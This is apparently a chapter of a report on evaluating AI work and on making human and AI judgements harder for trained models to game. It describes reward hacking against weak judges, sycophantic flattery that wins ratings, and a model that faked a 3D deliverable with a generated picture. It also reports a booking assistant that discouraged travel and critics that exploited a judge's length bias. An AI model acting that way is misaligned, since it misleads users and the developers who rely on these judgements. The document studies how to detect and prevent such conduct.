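Because expert review is slow and expensive, developers increasingly have AI models do it. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks and compared its verdicts with those of two other models. Each pair of models agreed on 72% to 77% of cases. Models can agree by making the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't mean they judge better than the experts.

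The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. The Center adjusted the agent's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human rate, then tried the agent on newer models.

| Systems judged | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
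| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier systems, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the systems well, so it could help a developer choose between them, but it greatly exaggerated how much they had improved. The Center for AI Safety says this is because an AI judge is weak at the same things as the AI worker, especially operating professional software. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was untextured and malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this.

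Optimisation may also have contributed. The researchers added a second agent to review each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised until this critic approved or the budget ran out. They found this improved the results. But work revised to get an AI critic's approval might also score unusually well with an AI judge, and they don't report a test that separates the two explanations.

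Developers can also turn experts' judgement into fixed criteria for an automated judge. *FrontierCode* (The Context, 2026) reports that the AI company Cognition had more than 20 open-source contributors, including lead maintainers, write down the standards they apply when reviewing code. The standards covered readability and style as well as correctness, and the contributors spent over 40 hours on each task. The research group Epoch AI evaluated models on its own staff's tasks, by the standards it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October.

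Such criteria cover much more than a test suite does, but if a developer trains a model to meet them, the model may learn to do so without doing good work. The criteria can also be wrong from the start, like the rubric for social harmony that rewarded a model for leaving users' errors uncorrected. A person reading the work can object to something that nobody has listed. Once someone has found a faked picture, a developer can add a rule requiring pictures to match the 3D model, and an automated judge can enforce that rule on every later project if it can operate the software. The judge will still miss any new trick that no rule covers, so people need to keep inspecting the files themselves.

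## Ways of collecting judgements that resist gaming

Inspecting every piece of work by hand is expensive, so developers will keep relying on quicker judgements for most of what they train and ship. They can make those judgements harder to game by changing when people give them, who gives them, how the judgements become rewards, and what help the judges get. Researchers have tried some of these remedies on real people, but others exist only as a formula or a conjecture.

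### Rating after the outcome

A customer who rates a shop assistant at the end of a conversation is partly rating how well she expects her purchase to turn out. She thinks the television will have the screen she wants because the assistant said so, and the assistant can get a higher rating by raising her expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by letting the judge learn what happened before giving a rating.

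Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so training used simulated ones. A large Llama model played a customer who talked to the assistant, chose one of three products or none, and found out whether the purchase had the required feature before saying which of two assistants had served it better. What the assistant said could affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer bought, so even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to oversell.

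Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people and scored each purchase. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had the feature, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
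| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally at first, so a developer who relied only on those early ratings would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served those people far better.

The remedy covers only the outcomes that the judge sees. If the simulation ends before the television breaks, false claims about its reliability still raise the assistant's rating. In the test with people, participants who didn't buy anything got no further information, so their second rating couldn't penalize an assistant for talking them out of a good purchase. This matters because the booking model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to discourage people from travelling when it couldn't book their tickets.

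A small field study suggests that real users revise their ratings too. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with chatbots, and to rate them again when they opened an email on the same subject, on average 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force.

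The fall in trust is only just statistically significant (p = .045), and it was one of five changes the researchers tested. A matching email doesn't show that anyone had acted on the advice. Repeated questioning also made at least one participant more sceptical of the chatbot's praise, so some of the fall in trust may come from asking people twice. Another 111 conversations never got a second rating, even though the researchers paid participants.

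Anderson and colleagues want developers to judge assistants by outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal, but they acknowledge that these are hard to train on. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem: if someone's month goes well after a hundred conversations, the developer can't easily tell which reply helped, or whether any did. Training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, and there is much more data on immediate approval than on these outcomes.

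### Long product experiments

A company can also wait to see how users' behaviour changes. Showing more ads may raise revenue in a short A/B test, but people who see many poor ones may gradually learn to ignore all ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google separated this learning from the immediate effect of the ads on the page.

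To measure what users learned from a new version, Google showed it to one group for about three months while another group saw the old one, then showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned. Running an ordinary test for longer wasn't enough, because the immediate effect was often much larger than the effect of learning and shifted with the season and with other changes to the site.

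This method gives no answer until the experiment ends. To track users' learning as it happened, the team also showed the new version to a new random set of ordinary users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same page as the long-term group but had used the old version for months, so comparing the two groups isolated the effect of experience with the new version.

Google found strong user learning on phones and cut the number of ads there by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. But each study took about three months, so the team had very little data for predicting how users would react to other changes.

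A chatbot company could use the same design to find out whether months of flattery change how people use an honest assistant, but the result would be harder to interpret. Google lost money when users ignored ads, so harm to users also appeared as a loss to the company. A chatbot that made people dependent would instead produce a lasting rise in use, which the company might count as a success.

Facebook has used a related design to measure many changes together. It keeps a group of users out of its product experiments, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Suppose a company ships 20 changes that each seemed to raise satisfaction by 1%. Satisfaction should then be about 22% higher than in a group that got none of them. If some of the gains were due to chance, the difference will be smaller, but the comparison won't show which changes were responsible.

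### Asking someone other than the user

Waiting doesn't help when users never find out that they were wrong, but a developer can ask someone else to judge the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a judge might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief because the judge may hold the belief too, or may find the agreeable answer kinder. They conjecture that independent judges would produce less sycophantic models, based on the first reason.

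The choice of judges could determine whether training raises or lowers a model's agreement with a misconception. Suppose people who hold the misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, everyone else chooses it 35% of the time, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time. If the people who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, optimisation at strength 1 raises agreement to 63%. If the judges are instead a random sample in which one person in five holds it, they choose the agreeing answer 44% of the time, and the same training lowers agreement to 25%. The benefit would be greatest for unusual beliefs, because training increases agreement once more than a third of the judges share the misconception.

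Independent judging does not address the second reason, since a stranger can also prefer the kinder answer. Strangers also may not know what the user meant by "make it punchier". A developer could ask the user whether the assistant understood the request, and ask somebody else whether the answer was correct. A simple test of the conjecture would be to have both strangers and the people who wrote the prompts rate the same pairs of answers.

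Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of annotators. Community Alignment, the dataset with annotators from five countries, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. However, its annotators may also have understood their task differently, so their variety may not be the reason. A varied group helps most with errors that differ between people.

### Giving other people a veto

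Advice about a quarrel also affects people who never see the conversation. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's estimates of what those people would accept.

Suppose a busy researcher asks whether AI can write their peer reviews. The model lists people with an interest in the answer and keeps the three most relevant, such as the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner. It writes ten replies, some from these people's points of view, because models tend to take the user's side by default. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each person, including the user, would accept each reply. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes. The veto prevents an enthusiastic user from outweighing a badly wronged colleague, which could happen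 if the judgements were averaged.

The researchers report large reductions in sycophancy on four tests. Lower is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General requests for advice: gap between how often the model and people endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of harmful intent: model endorses the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Conflicts where the top reply on Reddit blamed the user: model sides with the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
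| One conflict told by each side in turn: model sides with both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The method also made Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers studied most closely, more likely to blame users whom Reddit had cleared, though it still gave the best verdicts overall. The researchers trained models separately for each test, on questions of the same kind, so the figures don't show how a single assistant would do on all four. Some models began to reply as if they were the injured party and describe their own hurt feelings, until a further round of training stopped this.

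No real stakeholders took part. The model's guesses about them may contain stereotypes, and another model scored the results. With enough training, a model could presumably learn to please imaginary stakeholders, as it could any other judge.

Training a model to stay neutral worked less well. The neutral model took a clear position on fewer than 1% of the harmful statements, but it often accepted the user's account of events. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid.

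### Correcting the reward

A developer can also keep the same judges and change what training rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing preference data by whether the user's claim is valid. In the earlier example, users were right in 80% of the comparisons, and a reward model that couldn't detect false claims raised agreement with them to 76%. If the developer reweights the data so that half of the claims are false, the reward model favours agreement only 52.5 to 47.5, and agreement reaches 41%.

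But this reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so it also gives less reward for agreeing with users who are right. The developer also needs someone to judge the claims first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on balanced data, so nobody knows how well this would work on real preferences.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the user holds a false belief:

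$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y).$$

Here $A(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They also derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement,

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its other responses. By their covariance theorem, no penalty is necessary unless $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

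Suppose again that judges prefer agreement 60 to 40 and that nothing else affects the score. Every agreeing response then scores 0.405 higher than every correction, so $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.405\beta}$ and the penalty is 0.405 at any strength. This penalty cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to its starting rate of 30%. When scores vary within each group, the penalty depends on the strength. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, it is about 0.47 at strength 0.3 and zero at strength 1, where those corrections already dominate.

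This way of preventing the increase keeps the model closest, in KL divergence, to what RLHF would otherwise have produced. For example, it leaves the order of the agreeing responses unchanged, so training can still favour the clearer ones. But it doesn't reduce sycophancy the model already had. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical, and a single penalty for all prompts would hold only average sycophancy steady.

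The penalty depends on a program that detects agreement and supplies $A(y)$. Open endorsement is easy to detect, but a response can also endorse a belief by leaving out the facts against it. Suppose that, before training, 24% of all responses agree in ways the detector recognises and 6% agree in subtler ways that it misses. With the penalty at 0.405 and the strength at 5, the subtle responses still receive the full reward for agreement, and they grow to about 33% of the total. Total agreement rises from 30% to 50%, while detected agreement falls from 24% to 17%.

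The developer must also identify which users hold false beliefs, or the penalty will discourage agreement with people who are right. Shapira and colleagues describe their correction as theoretical. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but they leave open whether the smaller correction preserves more of what RLHF does well.

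### Giving judges an opponent's view

A judge who can't find the fault in an answer may recognise it once someone points it out. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them, so each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A program verified the debaters' quotations. People judging the debates answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help and 78% with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer. When models were the judges, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, but more persuasive advisers, who had no opponent, made them less accurate.

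In later studies, the debaters had no hidden text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics in front of non-experts. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. With weighted voting by several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Each figure is uncertain by roughly 10 points because the study divided 507 people among five experiments. Individual judges may therefore have been little more accurate than a coin toss after the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a gain of 6.9% on claims about COVID-19, again with no benefit from a single adviser.

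However, an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared other kinds of assistance with letting people consult an accurate model freely, and found that the other kinds had no overall advantage in either of two studies. The researchers knew of no public test in which human judges did better with such a scheme than by freely consulting a modern frontier model.

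Free consultation has its own risk because a wrong model can be persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident of the answer. Arguing for the truth also gave AI less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and that advantage may shrink further as models improve.

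### Showing evidence without a verdict

Assistance can also be as simple as finding the relevant evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

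When the raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning, confidence and verdict made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help became harmful, so a developer has to keep checking that assistance still works.

### Critics during training

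A model in training has thousands of chances to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic makes those weaknesses harder to find. They trained a model on mathematics problems using RLAIF, which resembles RLHF but uses an AI judge in place of people. The judge was a weaker model that decided whether each solution was correct.

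Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap from 72.6%.

Critics can exploit the judge too. In early runs, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped critics from fully explaining complicated errors.

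*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge. In code and logic tasks, critics helped in three of five model pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before adding a critic.

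### Keeping one measure out of training

Kenton and colleagues could see the reward hacking because they had correct answers that they didn't use for training. Much of what people ask chatbots has no agreed correct answer, but a developer can hold back a measure of satisfaction in the same way. For example, it could ask a random 1% of users a week after a conversation whether the advice had worked, and never train on their replies.

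The held-out measure has to be substantially different from the rewarded one. In OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update, the thumbs ratings were too similar to the rewarded measure. Asking later, asking other people or asking about results makes the measure more likely to fall when the product gets worse. Khan and colleagues did something similar when they tested their debaters on AI judges whose preferences they hadn't used to select persuasive arguments, and the gain in accuracy carried over to those judges.

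A held-out measure becomes less informative if a team keeps using it to choose between models, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose versions of an assistant vary equally and independently in usefulness and flattery, and flattery raises users' survey scores half as much as usefulness does. For each release, a team builds four versions and ships the one with the best survey score. Ignoring random error, each release adds about 0.9 standard deviations of usefulness and 0.46 of flattery. After ten releases, the assistant is much more useful but also 4.6 standard deviations more flattering. Surveying new users each time doesn't prevent this, because new users like flattery too. Limiting the size of each step, as Meta's cap on win rates does, only slows the increase in flattery.

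Using the survey to pass or fail versions instead of ranking them gives the team less information to select on, but the team can still retry. If a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing each time, a team that keeps making small changes and resubmitting it has a 40% chance of getting it through within ten attempts.

A developer can limit the damage by using its ordinary ratings to choose between versions and consulting the held-out survey only for the version it intends to ship. It should set the pass mark beforehand and record every attempt. If the version fails, staff can read the conversations behind the low scores, as they would after an expert tester's veto, before anyone adjusts the model. The developer will be tempted to use the survey more often, as the freelance market did with its private ratings.
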